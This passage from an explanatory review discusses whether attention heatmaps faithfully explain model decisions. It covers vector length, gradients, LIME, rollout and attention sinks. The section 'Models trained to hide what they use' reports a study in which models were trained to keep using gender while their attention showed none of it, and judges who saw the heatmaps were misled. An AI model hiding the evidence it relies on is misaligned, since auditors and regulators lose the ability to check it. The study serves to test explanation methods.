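Kobayashi and colleagues applied this to BERT, a language model from Google, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT puts very large weights on a marker that separates paragraphs and means nothing by itself, yet changing those weights hardly affects its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the marker's vectors tended to be short where its weights were large, with a rank correlation of −0.69, so the two largely cancelled out. Common words also tended to have short vectors. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and the length of its vector was 0.75, compared with 0.06 between its rarity and its weight. BERT evidently reduces the influence of common words by giving them short vectors, which a heatmap of the weights cannot show.

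The same group trained a German-to-English translation model and used its attention to guess which German word each English word came from. In the best layer, weighting attention by vector length reduced the error against hand-made word alignments from 29.8% to 25.0%. This is a useful gain, but agreement with human translators is closer to a measure of plausibility than of faithfulness.

Length has no sign, so hours 2 and 3 in the hospital example would seem to push the output the same way. It also includes directions in the hidden state that the readout doesn't use. A hidden state of (0.1, 10) has a length of about 10, but a readout that uses only the first number gives it a score of 0.1.

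Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, add direction to the formula. If $o$ is the vector that the attention layer puts out, their measure is

$$c_j = \alpha_j\,\frac{\lVert u_j\rVert}{\lVert o\rVert}\,\cos(o,u_j)$$

This is the share of $o$ that comes from input $j$, measured along $o$'s direction. The shares sum to 1, and an input whose vector points against $o$ has a negative share. The shares can be hard to interpret when large contributions nearly cancel, as in the hospital example, where they would be −1.5, 15 and −12.5.

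Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested the measure on four language models with seven or eight billion parameters. They ranked the tokens (words or parts of words) of a text, set the vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero in every layer, and recorded how much worse the model became at predicting the text. Raw attention weights gave the worst ranking. Multiplying the weights by length improved the ranking, and adding direction improved it more.

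In Llama 3.1 8B, excluding the first token, the attention weight alone accounted for 45% of the variance in the new measure. Weight and length together accounted for 58%, and weight and direction for 83%. The measure is defined as the product of all three, so these figures don't validate it, but they suggest that omitting direction from a heatmap is more serious than omitting length.

The removal test left out the first token of a text and others of its kind. The first token receives a lot of attention, and its vector is short and tends to point away from the others. Kobayashi and colleagues had interpreted large weights on short vectors as a way for a model to collect almost no information. But when Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank the first token's vector towards zero, Llama's predictions steadily got worse, so a small contribution that opposes the rest can apparently still help the model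 predict.

### Multiplying the weight by the gradient

Both of these measures stop at the output of the attention layer, and a user wants to know about the decision. Multiplying each weight by the gradient of the final output with respect to that weight connects the two:

$$\alpha_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial \alpha_i}$$

With a linear readout, the gradient is $s_i$, so the product of weight and gradient is the contribution $\alpha_i s_i$, with the right size and sign. This partly explains why ranking by the product usually worked best among the rankings Serrano and Smith compared.

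The jet-engine model has several non-linear layers after attention, so its steps have no fixed scores and the product is only an estimate. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) derive it as a first-order Taylor approximation in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*. It treats the output as a straight-line function of the weights, so it shares the gradient's weakness where the output is flat. But unlike the present heatmap, it would show an engineer whether a given step lengthened or shortened the forecast.

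Some versions lose this advantage by setting negative gradients to zero. Eggen and colleagues do this, following earlier work, to concentrate on inputs that promote the output. In the alarm example, this would leave 0.06, 0 and 0.5, and the explanation would omit hour 2, the main reason there was no alarm. Eggen and colleagues then use the products to compute Shapley values without running the model on every combination of words. In the simplest of their three schemes, the value of a set of words is the sum of the words' products. Each word then adds the same amount whatever other words are present, so its Shapley value equals its product.

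There is also a choice about what to hold fixed. The gradient $\partial f/\partial\alpha_i$ changes one weight and leaves the others alone, although in the model they would have to shrink to make room. Differentiating with respect to the attention score, before the softmax, respects that limit:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_i} = \alpha_i\,(s_i - f)$$

This is the effect of removal without the division by $1-\alpha_i$.

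*Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) raises a different objection. A weight multiplied by a gradient is no longer a weight but an amount of output, in the output's units, such as metres. Methods that multiply these products from layer to layer still treat them as weights. The objection does not affect models with a single attention layer.

### How the weight enters gradients and LIME

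Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, worked out on paper how attention relates to post-hoc methods, which explain a model after training. Their model turns each word into a vector $x_t$, applies one layer of attention with several heads (parallel sets of weights), and averages the heads' linear readouts. It has no recurrent or convolutional encoder and no non-linear layer after attention. For a single head, the gradient with respect to a word's vector is

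$$\nabla_{x_t} f = \alpha_t\,W_v^{\top}w \;+\; \frac{\alpha_t}{\sqrt{d}}\,(s_t - f)\,W_k^{\top}q$$

where $W_v$ and $W_k$ are the matrices that produce values and keys, $q$ is the query and $d$ is its length. The term with $W_v$ is the effect of changing the word's value while the weights stay fixed. The term with $(s_t - f)$ is the effect of changing how much attention the word attracts, and it contains the same bracket as the removal formula. Jain and Wallace left out effects of this second kind when they cut the gradient at the attention layer.

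Both terms are proportional to $\alpha_t$, as the gradient was in Jain and Wallace's non-mixing model. But both also depend on the readout $w$, which can make a word with a large positive attention weight lower the output.

The post-hoc method that Lopardo and colleagues analyse most fully is LIME. It replaces random sets of words with a placeholder, runs the model on each altered text, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The coefficient of each word in that formula is its explanation. For a single head, they prove that the coefficient is approximately

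$$\beta_t \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\,\big(\alpha_t s_t - \alpha'_t s'_t\big)$$

where $\alpha'_t$ and $s'_t$ are the weight and score at the same position in a text made up entirely of placeholders. LIME therefore reports the word's contribution minus a placeholder's contribution. If the word's score is zero, its attention weight drops out of the formula, however large it is. Lopardo and colleagues count this as an advantage of LIME, because in that case the readout has cancelled the word's influence.

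The proof requires a long text of distinct words in a much longer window. It also requires the values and the exponentials of the attention scores to stay within fixed bounds, which means that no word in a long window can receive more than a small share of the attention. The result is therefore least certain for heatmaps with one or two bright cells, which are probably the ones users find most persuasive.

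The formula matched LIME's output well on film reviews, even when words were repeated. Lopardo and colleagues also tried a model with six layers, which their theory does not cover. On one negative review, the correlation between LIME's coefficients and the average attention weights in the first layer was −0.42. When they ignored the signs, it was 0.67, so the weights roughly matched the relative sizes of the coefficients but could not show their signs.

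They conclude that post-hoc methods offer more insight than attention weights. The formulas support this in that LIME and gradients account for the readout and raw weights don't. However, the formulas don't establish which explanation is faithful. LIME's result also depends on the choice of placeholder, just as leave-one-out depends on its reference.

### Highlighted inputs that lower the model's confidence

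How often does the sign problem arise in trained models? Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, devised a simple check. They take the input to which an explanation gives the largest value, positive or negative, remove it, and record the change in the model's confidence in its original answer:

$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat y} - f(x\setminus x^{*})_{\hat y}$$

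Here $x^{*}$ is the removed input and $\hat y$ is the original answer. If the explanation's value is positive, confidence should fall, making $\Delta C$ positive. A violation occurs when the signs disagree. Raw attention weights are always positive, so a violation means the model became more confident without the input it attended to most.

The test used nine datasets. Most of the models were hybrids with an LSTM or convolutional encoder followed by one attention layer, and others answered questions about photographs. The table gives the average share of violations.

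| Explanation | Encoder with attention | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random values | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| Attention weight | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Weight times vector length | 24.4% | 42.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 9.5% | 41.9% |
| Weight times gradient | 6.9% | 28.7% |

In about three out of ten cases, the part of the input that a hybrid model's heatmap highlighted most strongly counted against the model's answer. In one dataset of questions about photographs, the figure for raw weights was 40%. Many such cases occurred even among photographs where the weights closely followed the size of each region's influence. A user would have taken the brightest region as the reason for the answer when it was evidence against it.

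Liu and colleagues also tested the gradient's sign and size separately. On Yelp reviews, raw weights had 31% violations, and weights multiplied by the full gradient had 2%. Using only the gradient's sign gave 16%, and using only its size gave 15%. Size alone cannot make any value negative, but it probably helps because it changes which input ranks first, and an input with a very large effect usually supports the answer.

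The test is rather crude because it checks one input per explanation and counts a change in confidence of 0.001 as much as a change of 0.5. It also uses removal as the standard, so even an exact contribution can fail, as it would in the example with scores of 2 and 12. Removing words or image regions also creates inputs unlike those in the training data. To reduce this problem, Liu and colleagues averaged over three ways of removing an input.

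For the hybrids, the product of weight and gradient also beat raw weights on all four of the other measures that Liu and colleagues used. On Transformers, the product had far fewer violations than raw weights, but its rank correlation with the size of the inputs' effects was lower (0.13, compared with 0.36). Violations also became more common as the researchers added layers to the simpler models.

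More recent results suggest a modest gain for small Transformers. In *Reading Why*, Tongloy, Pongsopa and Jomtarak (2026) trained a two-layer Transformer to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then deleted the top-ranked word from each of 1,000 sentence pairs.

| Ranking | Answers changed by deleting the top word |
|---|---|
| Random | 5–6% |
| Word's vector times its gradient | 14% |
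| Integrated gradients | 31% |
| Attention weight | 34% |
| Weight times gradient | 40% |
| Leave-one-out | 55% |

Leave-one-out is close to the best possible result here because it tries every deletion and picks the most damaging one. Multiplying attention by the gradient closed a little over a quarter of the gap between raw attention and leave-one-out, even though Tongloy and colleagues used a version that drops negative gradients. It also helped in two other attention models of similar size, by seven and nine percentage points. Gradients alone did worse than raw attention in the ordinary Transformer, so the attention weights do carry useful information.

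## Whether other weights could have produced the same decision

Jain and Wallace also tested heatmaps by changing the attention weights while keeping the inputs fixed. They argued that different weights "ought to yield corresponding changes in prediction", and that if they don't, the alternative weights are equally plausible as an explanation. Suppose a hospital model sounds an alarm with most of its attention on hour 28, but would have sounded the same alarm with most of it on hour 3. A heatmap highlighting hour 3 would fit the alarm just as well, so a doctor seems to have little reason to accept hour 28 as the explanation.

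Jain and Wallace open with a film review that ends by calling the film a waste of time. The model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and the heatmap highlighted "waste". They then found other attention weights that highlighted "was" instead and also gave 0.01.

### Shuffling the weights

For each test text, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed, randomly shuffled the attention weights across positions and ran the readout again. They did this 100 times and took the median change in the output. With two classes, their measure of change (total variation distance) is the change in the probability of either class.

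For many texts, shuffling the attention weights produced only a small median change in the model's output, even when one word had originally received a large weight. For the film review, the median change was 0.006. The main exception was the diabetes task, where shuffling changed the output a great deal when the model had detected diabetes. Jain and Wallace suspected that a few words almost determine that diagnosis, so the output changes when their weights are moved to other words.

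*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the debate that followed, overstates the result by saying that shuffling rarely affects the prediction. Tutek and Šnajder shuffled the weights of similar LSTM models and measured the F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected. On a scale of 0 to 100, the score fell by 5 points for film-review sentences, 13 for long film reviews and 22 for types of anaemia, and it fell to zero for diabetes.

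The effect of shuffling the attention weights also depended on the encoder's depth. On the task of telling baseball posts from hockey posts, shuffling lowered the score by 14 points with one LSTM layer, by 6 with two, and not at all with three. Tutek and Šnajder call the experiment with deeper models preliminary, but the pattern is what one would expect if extra layers make the hidden states more alike, so that changing the weights makes less difference.

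### Searching for very different weights

Shuffling is haphazard, so Jain and Wallace also searched directly for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals without changing the output. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum of about 0.69 when the two sets of weights have no step in common. For a text with original weights $\hat\alpha$, the search looks for $k$ alternatives that maximise

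$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{JSD}\big[\alpha^{(i)},\hat\alpha\big]+\frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{JSD}\big[\alpha^{(i)},\alpha^{(j)}\big]$$

subject to

$$\mathrm{TVD}\big[\hat y(x,\alpha^{(i)}),\,\hat y(x,\hat\alpha)\big]\le\varepsilon \quad\text{for every } i$$

The first sum rewards distance from the original weights, and the second rewards distance between the alternatives. TVD is total variation distance. The limit $\varepsilon$ was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering.

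The search often found weights whose divergence from the original weights was close to the maximum of 0.69. Such weights were only slightly harder to find when one of the original weights was large. Records in which the model had detected diabetes were again an exception, since very different weights usually did change the output.

Other weights that give the same output are easy to find. The three-hour hospital model from the previous section had weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, scores of 0.1, −2 and 5, and an output of −0.04. Weights of 0, 0.72 and 0.28 also give −0.04, although hour 1, which had the largest weight, now has none. With a linear readout, the weights have to satisfy only two equations, one for their sum and one for the output. Three time steps therefore leave one degree of freedom, and a film review of 179 words leaves 177.

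The search is even easier when the model's output is near 0 or 1. If the model gives a probability of 0.01, any new weights that push the output closer to 0 satisfy the constraint, however much they change the underlying score.

Weights can still affect a decision when other weights would have produced the same one. The hospital model's three weights can be put in five other orders, and four of them would set off the alarm. The adversarial search looks only for changes that make no difference, so it cannot measure how much a typical change would matter, and the shuffling test is better for that.

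### Wiegreffe and Pinter's replies

In the best-known response, *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the comparison of attention with gradients and leave-one-out convincing, but not the experiments with alternative weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first objected that attention weights can't be set independently of the rest of the model. In the jet-engine model, training sets the parameters that produce the weights together with the encoder and the readout. An engineer could not move the attention from cycle 28 to cycle 3 for one engine without changing these parameters, which would also change the heatmaps of all the other engines. Jain and Wallace changed the weights without changing the parameters, and searched for alternatives separately for each text. They therefore never showed that any model would produce the alternative heatmaps, whereas people want to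 explain the behaviour of a model that exists.

Their other objection was that an explanation need not be the only one, and they wrote that attention scores provide "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation". Many combinations of an LSTM's hidden states can produce the same answer, especially when the answer is a single number. The trained model used only one of them, and the existence of the others does not make a description of that one false.

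Jain and Wallace revised their paper after an online discussion of these points. The published version said that alternative weights often have "no effect" on the output, and the revision says "modest effects". In the revision, they also describe the experiments as measuring how far a heatmap "uniquely induces an output", and they accept that the search may be finding other plausible explanations.

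### Testing attention with proper baselines

Wiegreffe and Pinter also asked how much the weights normally vary and whether a whole model could learn the alternative weights. They ran four tests on Jain and Wallace's two-class tasks, using the same kind of LSTM.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first trained the model with all its attention weights fixed at equal values. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on telling world news from business news. They dropped both news tasks from their later tests on the grounds that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

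Tutek and Šnajder did something similar but put in the equal weights after training. The difference is striking.

| Task | Fall in F1, equal weights during training | Fall in F1, equal weights put in afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 6.9 | to zero |
| Type of anaemia | 3.9 | 21.6 |
| Long film reviews | 2.3 | 10.0 |
| Film-review sentences | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| Baseball or hockey post | 0.8 | 9.8 |
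| World or business news | 0.4 | 2.3 |

The falls are in points out of 100, and the two groups' models differed slightly. On every task, equal weights reduced performance more in a model trained with unequal weights than in one trained with equal weights. This supports the view that the parts of a trained model depend on one another. A large effect from swapping weights therefore doesn't show that the task needed attention, because the same design could have learned to perform almost as well without it.

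In their second test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models from different random starting points and compared their attention weights as a baseline. On film-review sentences the weights hardly changed. For patients without diabetes they varied considerably, so the very different weights that Jain and Wallace had found for those patients were less remarkable than they looked. This variation is a concern for hospitals, because retraining the same model on the same data could give a patient a different heatmap for no medical reason.

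Next came an adversary that had to be a real model. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a new LSTM, $a$, to imitate the outputs of the original, $b$, while keeping its attention weights away from the original's:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\Vert\,\alpha_b)$$

KL also measures the difference between two sets of weights, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly training pushes them apart. One set of parameters now has to work for every text.

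On all four remaining tasks, an adversary could produce models with about the same F1 as the original and attention weights that differed from the original's by an average JSD above 0.4. Pushing the weights further apart lowered F1 only a little on long film reviews, where it was still 0.888 at a JSD of 0.691. On diabetes, F1 fell to 0.645 at the maximum distance, which is worse than with equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the weights are fairly easy to manipulate, but that searching text by text had made this seem much easier than it is.

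Tutek and Šnajder questioned this test because an adversary that has to copy the original's outputs must also copy its mistakes, which may push it towards the same evidence and similar weights. They also pointed out that a high JSD does not show whether the new weights are misleading or just a second good explanation.

The result may not extend beyond classification either. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* reports that an attempt to train such adversaries for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another failed to produce different weights. Bibal and colleagues describe a similar division in 2019 work by Vashishth and colleagues, who found that altering the weights did significant damage in translation and in tasks that compare two texts, but much less when the model classified a single text.

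### Handing the weights to a simpler model

In their remaining test, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether the weights pick out useful words. They gave fixed weights from other models to a simple classifier that, like Jain and Wallace's non-mixing model, processes each word separately. The table shows the classifier's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | Long film reviews |
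|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original LSTM's weights worked better than those the simple model learned for itself, so they evidently carry information about which words matter for the task. The adversary's weights did much worse than the original's on three of the four tasks, but about as well on anaemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter suggest that a few telling words in the anaemia records made the helpful weights hard to replace, and the adversary's weights had stayed closer to the original's on that task.

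They took the table as evidence for attention, which it is for ordinary training. But the results on long film reviews also support Jain and Wallace's worry. The adversarial LSTM that supplied the weights had an F1 of 0.905 on that task, as good as the original. When the simple model used those weights, it scored 0.700, well below the 0.863 it scored with equal weights. So an LSTM's heatmaps can direct readers away from the useful words without any drop in accuracy to reveal the problem.

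The test also measures whether the weights are useful to a different model. It doesn't show that the LSTM itself relied on the words it weighted most, because its hidden states mix information from many words.

### What an alternative heatmap proves

According to a survey by Bibal and colleagues, Jacovi and Goldberg traced part of the disagreement to different assumptions about what an explanation should do. Jain and Wallace compared explanations of the same output, while Wiegreffe and Pinter asked about the model that produced it. Bibal and colleagues also report a more radical argument by Grimsley and colleagues in 2020 that attention cannot be isolated from the rest of a network, so the weights alone can never causally explain its behaviour.

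The narrower version of Jain and Wallace's claim seems right. If very different weights would have produced the same output, we cannot say that the model needed to weight the inputs as it did. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) also concludes that observing one attention pattern does not prove it was necessary.

Other weights would also have produced −0.04, but the hospital model used the original weights to calculate it, so they still contributed to the result. The model's heatmap is misleading because it leaves out the scores, and it would be misleading even if no other weights could have produced the same number.

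How much non-uniqueness matters depends on what the user wants to know. It doesn't prevent anyone from describing the calculation the model carried out, but it is a serious problem for a doctor who takes the heatmap to mean that the alarm depended on the highlighted hour, when evidence from another hour would have been enough. Jain and Wallace thought that a model should highlight all the plausible explanations in such cases, although they accepted that others might be satisfied with one sufficient explanation. Attention weights don't show whether they highlight all the plausible explanations or only one that is sufficient.

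### Models trained to hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, avoided the objection about swapped weights by training models whose own weights were misleading. They chose a set of forbidden words, such as "he", "she" and "Ms.", and added a penalty to the training objective:

$$\mathcal{R}=-\lambda\log(1-\alpha^{\top}m)$$

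Here $m$ is 1 for forbidden words and 0 for the rest, so $\alpha^{\top}m$ is the total attention on forbidden words. With $\lambda=1$, the penalty is 0 when that total is zero, 0.69 when it is 50%, and 4.6 when it is 99%. The formula penalizes attention to the forbidden words but doesn't stop the model from using them.

In one task, Pruthi and colleagues trained models to decide from a short biography whether someone was a surgeon or another kind of physician. They removed most of the female surgeons and male non-surgeons from the data, which made gender a useful clue. An LSTM with attention was 96.4% accurate and placed 50.3% of its attention on gender words. With the strongest penalty on attention to those words, their share fell below 0.01%, and accuracy was 96.7%. A model trained on biographies without gender words was only 93.3% accurate, so the penalised model was presumably still using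 them.

In a second task, the LSTM had to identify the gender of the person in a biography, and the pronouns defined the correct answer. It was 63.3% accurate when the pronouns were removed. When they were present and the penalty was applied, it was 100% accurate even though it gave them practically no attention.

The method did not always work. When Pruthi and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to each film review and forbade attention to the review itself, the LSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to about 61%. BERT, a much larger model, stayed above 90%.

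With the attention on the pronouns' hidden states set to exactly zero after training, the LSTM still identified gender correctly in over 99% of biographies, because its encoder had copied the information into neighbouring states. A model without an encoder fell to about 50% in the same test, because it had relied on the pronouns' tiny attention weights and made the pronouns' vectors longer to compensate. The penalty rewarded both methods, which ordinary models also use to some degree.

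Pruthi and colleagues then showed heatmaps to three graduate students, who judged 50 predictions from each of three models. All three models were about 96% accurate and used gender.

| Heatmap shown | Predictions judged to be influenced by gender | Trust in the heatmap (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 66% | 3.00 |
| Wiegreffe and Pinter's kind of adversary | 0% | 1.00 |
| Attention with the penalty | 0% | 2.67 |

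The students trusted the penalised heatmaps almost as much as the unpenalised ones. The penalised heatmaps still highlighted sensible words such as "medicine", whereas the other adversary usually put all its weight on a single uninformative word. Three judges are very few, but they agreed almost perfectly. Their mistake was understandable because the heatmap was their only evidence about gender, and it showed no gender words.

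This deception takes deliberate effort, so the study gives no reason to think that ordinary training often produces it. But a hospital or regulator should not accept a clean heatmap as proof that a model ignores a protected characteristic. A far better check would be to change "Ms." to "Mr.", along with the other gender words, and run the model again.

### Redirecting attention in language models

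In a more recent experiment, Dangal and Shakya (2026) changed the attention in language models and checked whether the models' behaviour changed accordingly. Their paper, *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, covers four small models with between 124 million and 3.2 billion parameters. They asked whether articles, prepositions and punctuation help a model carry context forward, and whether more attention to them would help it further.

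They added a constant of up to 2 to the attention scores of these tokens in every layer, before the softmax. At a distance of five tokens, this raised the average attention on them by 16% to 24%. GPT-2 and the smaller of two LLaMA models showed no significant improvement in their ability to retain earlier context. OPT improved at short distances but got worse at longer ones, for a net effect of about zero. The larger LLaMA model got worse by up to five percentage points.

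Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes what a model does without controlling it, and that these tokens matter through the information in their hidden states. This conclusion is stronger than their evidence, since each LLaMA result comes from two runs and they did not check whether attention had shifted at the longer distances. The shift was also small in absolute terms, from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in the smaller LLaMA.

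Dangal and Shakya's second argument is based on a test in which models had to recall a name from earlier in the text. At 80 tokens, OPT succeeded in 84% of trials and the smaller LLaMA in 58.5%. They say fading attention would produce the opposite result. But by their own figures, LLaMA's attention fades more with distance than OPT's, and LLaMA also had the worse recall, so if anything the comparison counts against their conclusion.

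Nearly the same intervention has clear effects when it targets other tokens. In *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) added a constant to the attention scores of the user's instructions, also in every layer. Across 15 tasks with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, this matched or beat the other methods they tried for making the model comply, including giving it the instruction alone. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (2025) gives an example in which a model obeyed instructions to use the word "blue" and avoid discussing investments only after its attention to them was raised.

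The results are compatible because the effect of extra attention depends on what the attended token contributes. In the one-layer case from the previous section, extra attention to a step changes the output little if the step's score is already close to the output. Extra attention to a comma may therefore leave the answer unchanged, even though extra attention to an instruction changes it. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) makes the same point about large language models: a token's contribution depends on both its weight and its value vector.

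The amount of attention each input receives is therefore a poor way to compare inputs. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five kinds of text meant to change how a struggling model behaved. The kind that received the most attention had no effect, and the only kind that worked ranked third in attention. For the same reason, *Concept-Grounded Attention* (2026), which describes a method for altering attention, treats a change in the weights as necessary but not sufficient evidence of a change in the output, and tests the output separately.

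Raising attention to the instructions also lowers it for the rest of the text, because the weights must sum to 1. Guardieiro and colleagues warn that a large boost can suppress details the model needs for its answer. In the example about investments, an extreme setting made the output incoherent.

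## Tracing inputs through several layers of attention

Most of the heatmaps discussed so far come from models with one attention layer. Many recent hybrids put a stack of Transformer blocks after the convolutional or recurrent encoder, so an input reaches the output through several layers of attention. *TransUNet-GradCAM* (2025) uses a convolutional network with Transformer blocks in the middle to outline foot ulcers in photographs.

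In self-attention, a Transformer block compares each step's query with the keys of all the steps. Each step therefore gets its own row of weights, so a window of 30 cycles has a 30 by 30 matrix of weights instead of a single list. A layer usually does this several times in parallel with different learned matrices, and each parallel calculation is called a head. The layer joins the heads' outputs end to end and multiplies them by another learned matrix, the output projection. A residual connection then adds the step's previous hidden state to the result, which carries its earlier information forward. Finally, a small feed-forward network processes each step separately, and a second residual connection adds the network's input to its output.

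A model with six layers and eight heads computes 43,200 attention weights for an input of 30 cycles, so a designer who wants a heatmap of 30 cells has to reduce them. One simple way is to keep only the last layer's row for a single step. Nguyen and colleagues did this for their jet-engine Transformer, using the row for the latest cycle. But the last layer's weights apply to hidden states from the layer below, each of which already combines many steps. A weight of 0.8 on step 2 therefore applies to all the information combined at position 2, much as it would in a recurrent encoder.

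### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways of tracing the weights back to the first layer. The simpler one, attention rollout, starts by averaging the heads in each layer, which gives one matrix $A_\ell$ per layer. To allow for the residual connection, it mixes that matrix half and half with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for each step keeping its own state. It then multiplies the layers together:

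$$\hat A_\ell=\tfrac12A_\ell+\tfrac12I,\qquad R=\hat A_L\cdots\hat A_2\hat A_1$$

Two layers and two steps are enough to show the effect. Let the attention matrices be

$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.8\\0.6&0.4\end{pmatrix}$$

Mixing each with the identity matrix gives

$$\hat A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.95&0.05\\0.25&0.75\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat A_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\\0.3&0.7\end{pmatrix}$$

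and the product is

$$R=\hat A_2\hat A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.67&0.33\\0.46&0.54\end{pmatrix}$$

For the first output, the last layer alone gives step 2 a weight of 0.8, but rollout gives step 1 the larger share, 0.67. Step 1 contributes 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 through position 1 and 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 through position 2. Even without the residual adjustment, step 1 would get 0.58, because half of position 2's state came from step 1 in the first layer.

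Attention flow uses the same adjusted weights but treats them as pipe capacities. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, and the method finds the most that could flow between the output and each input. In the example, step 1 gets 0.6 through position 1 and 0.25 through position 2, a total of 0.85, and step 2 gets 0.45. The totals need not sum to 1 because the method computes each one separately. In deeper networks the routes share pipes, so the calculation takes much more work. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that doubling the number of steps multiplies the work by 4 for rollout and by 16 for flow.

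They tested both methods on a six-layer Transformer that predicted whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. For each sentence, they compared the weights with leave-one-out scores. The rank correlation was 0.29 for the last layer's raw weights, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. Both methods did much better than the last layer's raw weights, although the first layer's raw weights reached 0.69 without any tracing.

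### What rollout leaves out

Rollout uses only the attention weights and ignores the value vectors, the output projection, the feed-forward networks and the rescaling of vectors between layers. If step 1's value vectors in the example were all zero, its share would still be 0.67. The half-and-half mix is also an assumption, since the real balance depends on the size of the old state relative to what attention adds to it. The calculation doesn't refer to the output either, so a hospital model's rollout map would be the same whether a designer wanted to explain the evidence for the alarm or the evidence against it.

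In a hybrid model, rollout also stops too early because it traces attention back only to the hidden states of the convolutional or recurrent encoder, not to the input. Its "step 1" is the first of these hidden states, which may depend on the whole input window.

The good result on verbs has not carried over well to other models. When Abnar and Zuidema tested DistilBERT on film-review sentences, the rank correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. In *TransUNet-GradCAM*, rollout's faithfulness score was −0.069, although a good map should score well above zero. The paper still concludes that rollout represents its network's internal computation more faithfully than a method based on the convolutional layers.

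Another problem is that the rows of the rollout matrix tend to become more alike as layers are added. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, trained Transformers with 3 to 20 layers to estimate people's age from 72 blood and clinical measurements. They measured how far apart the rows were by taking half the largest total absolute difference between any two rows. In the two-step example this is 0.21, the product of 0.70 for the first layer and 0.30 for the second. For larger matrices, the layers' values don't generally multiply so exactly, but the rows still tended to converge. Averaged over the test set, the measure was 0.17 with 3 layers, 0.0008 with 11 and about a millionth with 20, while accuracy hardly changed.

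A deep model's rollout map is therefore nearly the same for every output position. In Biccari and colleagues' study, the map was also rather flat, since moving 7% or 8% of the weight would have made all 72 measurements equal. Rollout's six highest-ranked measurements overlapped substantially with those from an approximate form of SHAP, but the complete rankings were almost unrelated. For these reasons, Biccari and colleagues use rollout to study how attention spreads information, not to explain the predictions. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) reports a similar result for images. On a standard vision Transformer, rollout maps were very stable but nearly flat, and their faithfulness correlation was −0.023.

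### Attention sinks

Some large weights have little to do with the content of the step that receives them. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, even when no step contains useful information for it. Trained models often give most of the weight to one uninformative step, called an attention sink. In language models the sink is usually the first token. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) explains that this token's short value vector keeps the large weight from adding much to the head's output. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the first token gets the largest weight in 98% of the heads of LLaMA and other widely used language models. In vision Transformers the sinks are patches of plain background.

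Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that some tasks require a softmax model to form an attention sink. In the paper's task, the model must output zero everywhere except at a trigger token, where it must output the average of the tokens up to that point, excluding a blank first token. If a one-layer model put noticeable weight on ordinary tokens where the output should be zero, their value vectors would have to be close to zero, but the average at the trigger depends on those vectors. As the error shrinks, nearly all the weight at positions other than the trigger must therefore go to the first token. For models with several layers, the proof guarantees only that a sink appears in some layer at some position.

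Ran-Milo also showed that attention whose weights don't have to sum to 1 can solve the task without putting any weight on the first token. His trained models behaved as the theory predicted. The task is artificial, but he points to a head in Gemma 7B, a Google language model, that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token.

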